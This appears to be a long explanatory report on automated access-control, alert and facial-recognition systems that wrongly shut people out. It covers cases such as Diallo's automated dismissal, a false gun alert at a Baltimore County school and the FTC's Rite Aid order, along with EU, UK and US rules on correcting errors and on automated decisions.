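Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in California, wrote in 2018 that a large company's computers had dismissed him eight months into a three-year contract. News outlets retold the story, including the BBC in *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018). The details come from Diallo, and the company might describe the events differently.

A larger firm had taken over Diallo's employer, and his former manager, who was being laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in the new system. When the old contract expired, the software treated him as dismissed. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* argues that AI was not to blame, because a human error had triggered an old-fashioned, badly designed system.

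Once somebody, or in this case an expiry date, starts a dismissal, "each order completion triggers another order", as Diallo puts it in a report held by the AI Incident Database. The software disabled his key card, emailed security about him, then disabled his Windows account and his account on Jira, a program for tracking work. Several people tried to help:

| When | What people did | What the software did next |
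|---|---|---|
| First day | A guard let him in with a button when his card failed | Kept the dismissal on record |
| Second day | His manager escorted him in, because his name showed in red and the desk could not print a temporary badge | Sent his recruiter a message that a dismissed worker's badge had been used |
| Later that day | The director phoned the support team and told them to restore everything | Carried on with the remaining orders |
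| Third day | He came to work with the director's approval | Locked him out of everything but one Linux computer, and told security to escort him out |
| Next three weeks | Managers passed the case to more and more senior people | Kept sending orders to revoke his access |

The guard and the manager each gave Diallo an override, and the director tried to fix the problem. As far as his account shows, none of them changed the dismissal record or stopped further orders. The company took three weeks to resolve the problem, and he lost three weeks' pay. In an extract from his blog post circulated by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, he describes his manager and director standing "powerless" as he packed his things.

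To correct an error like this, the company has to change the original record, cancel any orders the software hasn't yet carried out, and reverse those it has. In another report in the AI Incident Database, Diallo wrote that a disabled key card could not be enabled again. If a step can't be reversed, the software should require someone's approval before taking it. According to ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018), his manager knew nothing about the dismissal. A message asking her whether to renew or end the contract would probably have prevented it.

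### Sending the correction after the error

A correction should go through the same channel as the original message. In Baltimore County it did at first, but as a separate text that competed with the alert for the principal's attention. Changing the alert itself would have been better. If the video page had displayed "Cancelled at 19:06" across the image, the principal could hardly have missed it. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

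People also need a way to forward an alert with its current status, such as a link, because a screenshot won't show that the alert was later cancelled. According to the lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone.

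Dispatchers could send officers straight away and make that check while the officers are driving, so that it doesn't delay the response to a real shooting. The police took up to six minutes to reach Kenwood, which was long enough to radio them that the school had cancelled the alert.

The group also recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. This makes sense for someone who has seen only the camera image, as the principal had. It should not apply to a teacher who sees a gun in the corridor, because the reviewers may have been wrong.

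All of this requires software that can cancel an alert, which buyers shouldn't take for granted. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticised the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which oversees a national public warning system, for not adequately requiring software vendors to include functions such as a preview or a cancel option, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Report Underscores FEMA's Oversight on Alert & Warning System*. FEMA then planned to add such requirements to its agreements with the authorities that send the warnings, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*. A landlord can include similar requirements in a purchase contract.

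#### Confirmation of receipt

A cancellation can be sent without anyone reading it. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, a state committee found that many teachers had not reliably received the school's alerts. The reasons included poor wifi and phones that were off or that staff didn't always carry, according to Good Morning America. Frequent alerts about people fleeing from police near the schools had also led staff to respond less urgently to all alerts.

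The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that somebody misses the correction. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of missing it, independently of the others. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 54%

With five recipients it is about 23%. But with fewer recipients, fewer people hear early about a real gun. Asking each recipient to tap a button to acknowledge the cancellation avoids this trade-off. The safety office then phones anyone who hasn't done so after a minute or two. At Kenwood, the office would have had about ten minutes to reach the principal.

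#### A list of everyone who has the data

The sender can correct only the copies it knows about, so a system should log every person, shop and program it sends an alert or watchlist entry to, and staff should add anyone they tell by phone. The error is fully corrected when every recipient on that list has confirmed the change. For Diallo, the list would have included the key card system, the security desk, his recruiter and each of his accounts.

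A correction should go only to those who received the error. If a shop wrongly accused a customer of theft, telling every branch in the country that the accusation was false would spread it to staff who had never heard of it. Branches that received the accusation need to delete the entry, but they can do so without being told what the customer supposedly did.

#### Expiry dates

Some corrections will get lost whatever the operator does. An expiry date on every watchlist entry limits the damage, because a forgotten copy eventually stops producing alerts. Each copy has to include the date, or a branch could keep an entry that head office deleted long ago. Anyone who wants to extend a ban should have to review the evidence again.

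But expiry dates also got Diallo dismissed and kept the electrician off the ninth floor. An operator can let bans lapse automatically, since this restores a person's access. Because a lapsed permission locks someone out, the operator should warn the worker and a manager some days before it ends, so that one of them can say if the date is wrong.

### What went wrong at Rite Aid

Fixing one person's record does little if the system keeps producing the same kind of error. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid led to detailed rules for supervising such a system. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Two contractors helped it build a watchlist with tens of thousands of images. Many were low quality, and some came from employees' phones or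 news stories.

The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer with someone put on the list for an incident thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave, called the police, or accused them in front of friends and family. False matches were more likely in shops where the largest group of local residents was Black or Asian than in shops where it was white.

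The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, or even asked its vendors whether they had. It also had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards. A later version let staff report a "bad match", and company policy required them to do so, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did.

Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied these allegations when it settled, two months after filing for bankruptcy. A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February.

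### The programme in the order

The FTC's attached *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops and pharmacies and on its websites for five years. It also sets conditions for other biometric security systems, such as those that recognise people by their voice or walk, and these conditions would apply to facial recognition after the ban.

| Duty | What it involves | How often |
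|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | Likely harm from wrong outputs, test results, training data, shop locations, and whether customers can avoid the system and still use the shop | Before use, then at least every 12 months |
| Accuracy tests | Consenting volunteers, realistic conditions, and error rates by group | Before use, then at least every 12 months |
| Records | Whether staff judged each output inaccurate, and what they did because of it | Every output |
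| Watchlist review | Removal of images that are poor, too old, linked to two or more wrong outputs, or added without a reasonable basis | At least monthly |
| Staff training | How to judge an output, and how bias affects that judgement | At least yearly |
| Review of staff actions | Better training, and removal of staff who put customers at risk | At least yearly |
| Report to the board | The assessment, the programme and any updates | At least yearly |
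| Deletion | A schedule for each type of biometric data, normally five years at most | Before use |

The accuracy tests have to reproduce the conditions in the shop, including the role of the staff, so a vendor's laboratory score would not be enough. Testers must also check the results against something other than the system's own output, such as an identity document.

The monthly review helps people who resemble somebody on the list, because it removes any image linked to two or more wrong outputs. Such an image is likely to produce more wrong outputs, even if it shows a real thief. The shop loses a chance to catch that thief, but it can look for a better photograph.

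The order also makes Rite Aid correct past mistakes that reached other companies. Within 60 days, it had to identify every third party that had received the customer images or anything derived from them, including models and algorithms. It had to tell them to delete the material and confirm this in writing, then forward each confirmation to the FTC within ten days of receiving it. In effect, Rite Aid had to compile, years late, a list of recipients with confirmation of receipt. Government bodies are exempt, so a police force that received a customer's photograph might never learn of the problem.

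#### Notice and complaints

If Rite Aid uses a biometric system that the order allows, it must notify people in writing on two occasions. One is when it adds someone to a watchlist. Before doing so or promptly afterwards, it must tell the person the reason, how long it will keep the data, and how to get a copy of the image.

Customers must also get a notice when staff act on an output in a way that could cause them physical, financial or reputational harm. They should receive it before the action or, if that isn't feasible, at the time. It must include the date, approximate time and place of the output, what staff did, and how their action related to the output. Both notices must provide an email address, an online form, a postal address and a phone number.

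The wording covers any customer against whom staff act "in connection with an Output". That would probably include someone whom staff mistook for the person in the alert, as happened to the Sainsbury's customers. A search of the watchlist would not find such a person.

Rite Aid may omit either notice if safety concerns or the nature of a security incident prevent it from giving that notice. This exception is sensible when the person is violent. But the company decides when it applies, and most shoplifting could be called a security incident. An operator that adopts these rules should record each use of the exception and the reason for it, so that someone can check whether it has become routine.

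The company must send a customer who complains written confirmation within seven days, and a written answer within 30 days of that confirmation. For a complaint made on 1 March, the confirmation is due by 8 March and the answer by 7 April at the latest. The company must investigate whether the output was wrong, what contributed to any error, and whether staff responded properly. Its answer must state its finding on the output and the basis for that finding, and describe in general terms what the company has done.

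Thirty-seven days is a long time to be shut out of the local pharmacy. The complaint provisions don't suspend a ban during the investigation, require the company to let the customer back in afterwards, or require an independent reviewer. They offer less to a customer whom the system recognised correctly but who never stole anything, because the investigation concerns the system's output and the staff's response to it. The monthly watchlist review might still remove that customer's entry if nobody had a reasonable basis for adding it.

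#### The duty to stop

Rite Aid must not start or continue using a system if it lacks competent and reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate. The same applies if it has reason to believe that wrong outputs risk causing substantial harm, and changes to the programme have not substantially removed that risk in good time. The company must take all complaints into account when it judges this.

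The company can't use the system without good evidence that it is accurate, so critics don't have to prove that it fails. The order counts matches and alerts as outputs, so a shop where most alerts are false would struggle to meet this test, even if the system correctly ignored many innocent customers. A company could reply that each correct "no match" is also an output, and the definition may be broad enough to include it.

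#### Employees at the door

The order excludes systems that identify Rite Aid's own employees, contractors or agents in connection with their work, as long as they have given express consent. Most office doors with face matching identify workers in this way. If a face reader locked out a warehouse worker, the worker would therefore have no right under the order to a notice or an answer within 37 days. Consent has to be freely given, so an employer that offered no other way in might not qualify for the exclusion. Even then, the notice and complaint rules protect customers of shops and pharmacies, so a worker contesting a refused entry would probably have to rely on other law.

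### Dividing the work between operator and vendor

The order makes Rite Aid, the operator, responsible for meeting its requirements, and the company can't excuse a failure by blaming a supplier. Rite Aid must choose capable service providers and require them by contract to follow the programme and hand over all the information it needs for its assessments. An earlier FTC order had already required Rite Aid to check its suppliers' data security. According to the FTC, the company conducted many of those checks orally and lacked supporting documents.

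The students' lawsuit in Maryland concerns what the vendor owes to the people its system affects. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, lists Omnilert, the school system and the county among the defendants. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent. According to the complaint, the company's human reviewers looked at the image, missed the error and forwarded the alert to the school system and the police.

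The students also accuse school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for a gun*). They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They filed the case on 17 November 2026, so it will probably be some time before a court decides who was responsible for what.

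Each side has a reasonable defence for part of the chain. Omnilert could not stop a principal from contacting a police officer, and the school system could not inspect Omnilert's model. A contract can assign each duty to whoever is able to carry it out:

| Task | Vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Supply test results and known weaknesses | Test the system in the building and decide whether it is good enough |
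| Alerts | Build in cancellation, live status and confirmation of receipt | Decide who gets alerts and who may cancel them |
| Watchlist | Delete entries on their expiry date, including copies | Have evidence for each entry and review the list |
| Corrections | Apply them everywhere and confirm by a deadline | Tell the person, restore access, and contact anyone staff told by phone |
| Recurring errors | Warn all customers about a fault found at one of them | Report errors to the vendor, and switch the system off if they continue |

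Vendors are better placed to notice recurring errors because they can compare sites. A school may see one strange alert and dismiss it as bad luck, while the vendor might have seen the same mistake at 20 schools that month.

### What to measure

Baltimore County's school system said that Omnilert was working as intended, and Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended it in the days after the incident, according to Government Technology. This is fair in a narrow sense, because the system sent the alert for review and the reviewers correctly judged it false. But an operator that counts only what happens inside the software would record Allen's case as a success, because the false alert was cancelled in two minutes.

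The time to restore access should therefore run from the first refusal until the person can reliably get in unaided. Diallo's support team might have closed his case on the second day, when the director told them to restore everything. The operator should report the slowest cases as well as a typical one. If nine people get back in after an hour and one after three weeks, the median is one hour and the average is about 51 hours. A manager who saw only those two figures would not know that somebody lost three weeks' pay.

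The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. If one building reverses 40 of 100 disputed refusals and another reverses five of 100, the second may have a better system, or its reviewers may simply agree with the computer. To find out which, an outsider could decide a random sample of the rejected disputes again without seeing the first answer.

Operators should also count repeat errors for each person and each site. At Rite Aid, this count would have revealed customers whom the system flagged at dozens of shops. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025) reports, citing a local television station, that Omnilert caused another large response at a second Baltimore County school soon after the Kenwood incident. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to compare schools. The comparison should use rates rather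 than totals, because four false alerts among 20,000 visitors are worse than six among 100,000.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software considers a moving object, not a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if dark skin in poor light makes an object harder to recognise. Comparing false alert rates between groups would be a better test.

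Such a comparison can be made without recording the race of everyone who walks past a camera. The Rite Aid order relies on tests with volunteers, and in its allegation the FTC compared shops by the racial makeup of the surrounding area. Area data are cruder, since a shop's customers may differ from the people who live nearby, but they can reveal a problem that needs investigating.

#### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

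A manager may point out that hardly anyone complains. But somebody who suffers an error will complain only if they know that a system was involved, find out where to complain, and think it worth the trouble. Roughly,

complaints = errors × share who know × share who find the right contact × share who bother

Suppose a chain makes 200 errors a year. If 20% of the people affected know about the system, half of those find the right contact, and 20% of those write in, the chain gets 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 complaints. The next year it halves its errors to 100 and starts handing out notices, so that 80% of those affected know about the system. It now gets 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8 complaints, twice as many as before, even though it made half as many errors.

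Rite Aid is close to the extreme case. According to the FTC, it did not tell customers about the technology and discouraged staff from revealing it. A customer accused of stealing could complain about rudeness, but would hardly have known to complain about a false match. Staff reports would not have made up for the missing complaints, because nobody made sure staff used the "bad match" function.

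The operator therefore has to look for errors itself. It could pick 200 alerts at random each quarter and have someone check them against the images and other evidence. If ten turn out to be false, the share of false alerts overall is probably between about 3% and 9%. If staff had marked only 1% of alerts as false, most errors were going unreported. At a door, the reviewer should sample refusals instead, and contact some of the people turned away to ask whether they should have been let in.

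An operator also needs these figures to meet a duty to stop. The Rite Aid order leaves the company to judge when a risk is substantial, and a manager who has just paid for the cameras may find it hard to admit that one is. It would be easier to agree on limits before the system starts. For example, a site could agree to switch the system off when a certain share of its alerts are false, and keep it off until somebody has found the cause.

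## What the law requires

Operators can choose to offer most of the safeguards described so far. The legal rights of a person who is refused access depend on where the building is, whether a human took part in the decision and, in the EU, where the camera is installed.

Two EU laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, so it applies to a plain badge reader as well as a face-matching camera. The AI Act covers only AI systems, and most of its duties apply only to those it classifies as high-risk.

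### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An operator may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

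The GDPR sets a stricter rule for face matching because it treats biometric data that identifies someone as especially sensitive. A solely automated decision based on such data needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Tenants can consent to a face reader, but their consent is hardly free if they have no other way into their homes. A landlord who relies on consent therefore has to offer a card or a key as well. China's measures aim to ensure such an alternative more directly.

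People on a shop's watchlist usually haven't given any consent. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning every customer's face to find a few people whom courts had barred from its shops.

In case C-634/21 (2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited when operators can argue that the computer only advises and a human decides. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

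Shops and their face-matching vendors divide the work in a similar way. If guards remove almost everyone the camera flags, a court could treat the alert as the decision and hold the vendor responsible for it. The ruling may not extend that far, because a similarity score only estimates who somebody is and doesn't predict what they will do, as a credit score does.

A human must also be able to change the outcome. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal found that the human checks behind Uber's exclusion of some drivers were little more than symbolic. If the guard who kept the ninth-floor door shut at 18:44 had no authority to open it, the decision was arguably still solely automated.

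### Is a refused entry significant enough?

The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect. Its recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities adds some tests: whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them.

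Under these tests, a tenant who spends a night outside has a strong case, while an office worker whom a receptionist lets in after two minutes has almost none. It is debatable whether losing one evening's work was a significant effect on the electrician, but losing the contract because the badge failed every day clearly would be.

Bans from shops are harder to judge. Losing access to the only pharmacy in a village matters more than losing access to one of six supermarkets. But a ban for alleged theft that other shops also enforce may be significant even in a city. Being refused entry to a concert is less likely to be significant, since missing it rarely changes a person's circumstances. For lifts, significance depends on whether the passenger can use the stairs.

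A dispute over a small sum can reach the Court of Justice. Case C-203/22 (2025) began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court did not have to decide whether losing that contract was significant, so the case is only weak evidence that a refusal this small would count. An operator could avoid arguing over significance by offering human review of every ban and of any refusal that staff don't resolve on the spot.

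### Reasons, records and corrections

When Article 22 applies, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dirutigliano and Baldini read the GDPR's provisions on this mainly as rights to information about the process, and leave open whether they include a right to a detailed explanation. The Court settled much of that question in C-203/22, holding that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data.

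Sending a complicated formula does not satisfy this duty, because few people could use it. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The electrician's message would meet that standard, since it gives the end date that the door system used. A message that gives only the similarity score the person needed might also meet it, but a regulator could reject that message because the Court said the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision.

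Vendors cannot refuse to explain a decision just because the method is a trade secret. The organisation must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Houston teachers had no such way to access the scores that led to their dismissal.

Other GDPR rights apply even if a human made the decision or the effect was minor:

- Access: a person can get a copy of their own data, normally within one month. The operator can extend this by two months for complex requests.
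- Correction: the operator must fix inaccurate data, such as an outdated end date.
- Restriction: if somebody disputes the accuracy of data, the operator must generally stop using it while it checks.
- Preservation: a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask the operator to keep it when the operator would otherwise delete it.
- Onward correction: the operator must tell everyone who received the data about a correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

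Together these nearly provide the hold on disputed records and the list of recipients that earlier sections recommended. The right to restriction could also suspend a ban during a review, because a shop that stops using a watchlist entry stops getting alerts from it. However, a shop may keep using the entry to protect other people's rights, and would probably cite staff safety. Restriction helps the electrician less, because even if the door stops using the disputed end date, there is still no valid permission on which to open it.

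The access right has limits too. In case C-579/21 (2023), a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Someone disputing a guard's conduct could argue that this exception applies. Rajah found, under the equivalent British rules, that a request for one's own data does not return an alert about somebody else.

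None of this opens a door. A tenant who is locked out at midnight has a right to an answer within a month.

### Which cameras the AI Act covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, and systems intended for those uses are generally high-risk. The list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their physical or behavioural traits with a database. The list excludes 1:1 verification, including at building entrances.

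Many door systems fit neither category neatly. A face reader that searches a list of 500 employees does more than check one claimed identity, but the employees walk up to it themselves. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it issued for consultation, classify such systems by whether the person actively takes part.

| Set-up in the draft | High-risk? |
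|---|---|
| Reader that compares a face with everyone allowed into a power plant | No |
| Reader at a home, for residents who agreed to register | No |
| Corridor that scans registered visitors as they walk through, while staff remove anyone else | No |
| Camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned people | No |
| Stadium wall or ceiling cameras, used to identify offenders after an incident | Yes |
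| Search for a suspected burglar's identity from a private security camera's image | Yes |

The draft's most surprising "no" is for the stadium entrance. The reason given is that visitors actively step in front of the camera to get in. Elsewhere, the draft states that telling people about a system is not enough and that they must consciously present themselves to a sensor, for example by standing in a marked zone and facing the scanner. An ordinary security camera above a turnstile hardly fits that description, so the final version may need to say more about the stadium.

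Whether a shop's facial recognition system is high-risk could depend on how its cameras are set up. Ceiling cameras that scan people as they walk in would probably count as remote biometric identification, and therefore be high-risk. If customers instead had to stop at a gate and face a camera, the shop could use the same software to search the same watchlist and exclude the same people without the system being high-risk. The Act's recitals justify treating verification more leniently on the grounds that it has a minor impact on people's rights. That is reasonable for a resident opening their own front door, but much less so for a customer on a shop's secret list of thieves.

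The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so adding a guard does not change it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Article 22 does not apply if a human really makes the decision. A vendor assesses for itself whether a listed system qualifies for one of the Act's exceptions, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, and must then document and register that assessment. It cannot apply for an exemption. The exceptions are unavailable if the system profiles people.

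Cameras that recognise only objects are not biometric systems. According to the European Commission, such cameras include those that search for weapons or follow somebody by a red scarf. A school in the EU could therefore use software like Omnilert's without having to meet the duties for biometric systems. Annex III separately covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, which might include an alarm that calls the police automatically. It also covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An access system that reports how long staff linger near certain doors could fall under that heading, even if the face reader beside it does not.

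### AI in lifts and heating

AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that EU lift law is among the relevant product laws.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that assigns lifts to shorten the average wait is therefore not high-risk, even if people on the top floor wait much longer. Software that decides whether the lift doors can close safely is probably still high-risk.

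A camera that stops a lift when it detects an e-bike appears to be a safety component, because it is meant to prevent a fire in the cabin. A landlord who adds one to an existing lift could still argue that it is separate equipment. Even if the camera counts as a safety component, that does little for a wheelchair user whose lift it stops by mistake, because the Act's right to an explanation and its duty to inform individuals cover only the systems listed in Annex III. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some technical requirements, including those on logging and oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

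A controller that saves energy in an office is usually neither a listed use nor a safety component. Annex III includes safety components in the public supply of heating, but the right to an explanation expressly excludes that whole category. The GDPR may not help either, because a command to slow a fan often contains no personal data. A worker in a stuffy room then has to rely on workplace safety law or the lease.

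### What the AI Act gives a person who is stopped

Suppose a shop in the EU uses ceiling cameras that do count as high-risk. In the Act's terms, the vendor is the "provider" and the shop is the "deployer". Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
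- the input data for any search that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The decision record needs much more than this list, which leaves out the match score, the threshold, who added the person to the watchlist and why, and what staff did, so it would not have settled a dispute like Horan's.

Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore its output and stop it. For remote identification, the shop may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That is stricter than the check by a single manager that Sainsbury's promised. But the two people only have to confirm that the face on camera matches the one on the list, not that the guard has approached the right customer. In the reported Sainsbury's cases, the guard approached the wrong one.

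AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the shop's other duties. The shop must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. It must tell individuals that they are subject to the system. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If the shop has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The Rite Aid order contains a comparable duty to stop.

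Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the person can demand a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a shop could not avoid it by having a guard approve the decision.

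The two rights overlap, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. I expect it to matter most in shops, where a human usually acts on the alert. Even there, a shopper can use it to get an explanation but not to demand a second look at the evidence or a return to the shop.

EU law goes further for platform workers, such as delivery riders. Dirutigliano and Baldini point to the directive on platform workers, which gives them both an explanation and a right to human review. No similar provision covers people seeking entry to a building.

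### When the duties start

These duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products such as lifts. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A shop that receives a request before then can answer that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

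The Act may never cover some high-risk systems, because it applies to those on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A shop could therefore buy its cameras in 2030 and owe customers none of these duties, provided the vendor sold the first set by 1 December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. Vendors often replace their face-matching models, so coverage may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

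### British shops and the human in the middle

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules have applied since February 2026, shortly after Rajah's ejection. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

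The Act made solely automated decisions easier to justify in general, but not those based on sensitive data such as face templates. These still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal requirement. The Act also created a list of "recognised" interests, including crime prevention, that organisations can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. An organisation that relies on one of these, such as a shop, may not take a significant decision by automated means alone.

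A British shop therefore has good legal reasons to make a person check an alert before anyone acts on it. But if that person's involvement is meaningful, the customer no longer has the rights under the rules on automated decisions to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. According to the firms, human mistakes caused what happened to Arnold, Sinkevych and Indge, so they probably had none of these rights.

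A guard probably does not take a decision outside the rules simply by acting on an alert. The Act requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far a decision was reached through profiling. A manager who compares the photographs, looks at the shopping and sometimes dismisses an alert is meaningfully involved, but a guard who removes whoever appears on the phone is only carrying out the computer's decision. How often staff dismiss alerts would be useful evidence of which kind of check a shop runs, though they would also have little reason to dismiss alerts from a very accurate system. The government can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation.

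Shoppers wrongly stopped by a human still have the general rights of access and correction. Since June 2026 they can also complain directly to the organisation about its use of their data. The organisation must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. Indge's ten-day wait for an apology would not have breached the 30-day limit.

### Correctly recognised at Madison Square Garden

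Most of these rules help people a system has misidentified or judged on bad data. They do much less for people it identified correctly but excluded under an objectionable rule, like the lawyers Madison Square Garden's company kept out of its New York venues. In *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, Lane (2026) describes how staff turned a mother away from Radio City Music Hall while she was accompanying a Girl Scout troop. She worked at a law firm that was suing the company.

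US discrimination law protects people from being excluded because of their race, religion or disability, but not because of their employer. But a decades-old New York law forbids theatres and concert halls from turning away most adult ticket holders without good cause. In 2022 a judge relied on it to order the company to admit lawyers who had tickets to concerts and shows. An appeal court lifted the order in 2023 because the law provides for damages instead. These are limited to $500 for each refusal, which a large company can easily afford.

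The state's liquor regulator took another route, charging the company with breaking rules that require licensed venues to be open to the public. The company's chief executive, James Dolan, sued the agency and lost, so the case continued. Kost (2026) reports in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork* that the agency dropped those charges in July 2026 as part of a settlement. Madison Square Garden, Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre instead each paid the maximum fine of $10,000 for an unauthorised corporate change unrelated to the lawyers.

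The settlement does not decide whether the exclusions are legal. The agency said it was not endorsing any exclusion policy or facial recognition practice and could still examine future complaints. It is also considering whether its rules should cover access to licensed venues. A licence condition would be a promising remedy because it could address the exclusion policy itself, and venues that sell alcohol have a strong reason to comply.

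Facial recognition software lets the company enforce a rule that would otherwise mostly be a threat, because no doorman could memorise the face of every lawyer at every firm with a case against the company. The company's spokesperson told Lane that people have always recognised one another's faces and that it now happens electronically. That is a fair description of a doorman recognising one familiar troublemaker, but not of a rule that covers so many people.

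### New York City's bills

New York City requires shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data to put up a sign. Guerrero reports that such signs appeared at a Wegmans supermarket in Manhattan in January 2026. Customers can learn from the sign that they are being scanned, but not whether they are on a list.

Two bills went to the City Council's technology committee in March 2026. One would ban face recognition in private homes. The other, sponsored by Councilmember Shahana Hanif, would stop businesses open to the public from using faces, irises, voices, fingerprints or walking styles to identify or verify customers. It would also bar them from selling or sharing the data. Customers could sue, with damages of up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation.

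By mid-August, Hanif's bill had the support of 28 of the council's 51 members and of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, according to Lane. Council Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it. A companion bill with further limits on selling and sharing biometric data did not yet have a majority. Portland, Oregon, already bans face recognition in shops.

A ban would spare people like Rajah from having to clear their names, because there would be no alert for staff to misread. It would also prevent opt-in uses, such as face scans for season-ticket holders who prefer them to cards. The lawyers' exclusion would formally remain, and staff could still check names on tickets against a list of law firms, although this would catch fewer people.

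### California, Colorado and Illinois

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in deciding whether to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Businesses must give notice in advance and explain the decision on request. They must also let people opt out, although in many cases they can offer an appeal to a human instead.

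Entry to a shop or stadium isn't on that list. An earlier draft would have covered profiling in publicly accessible places, which might well have included venue cameras, but the regulator removed that provision in 2025. Building access could matter when it is part of a decision about work. If software suspended a contractor and disabled the key card with no human involved, as happened to Diallo, the rules might apply to the suspension. They probably also cover a landlord who refuses a flat to an applicant on the basis of a score, but a tenant whose fob fails one evening would struggle to show that they were denied housing.

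California's general privacy law partly fills the gap by letting people request their personal data from larger businesses and have errors corrected. The business normally has 45 days to reply.

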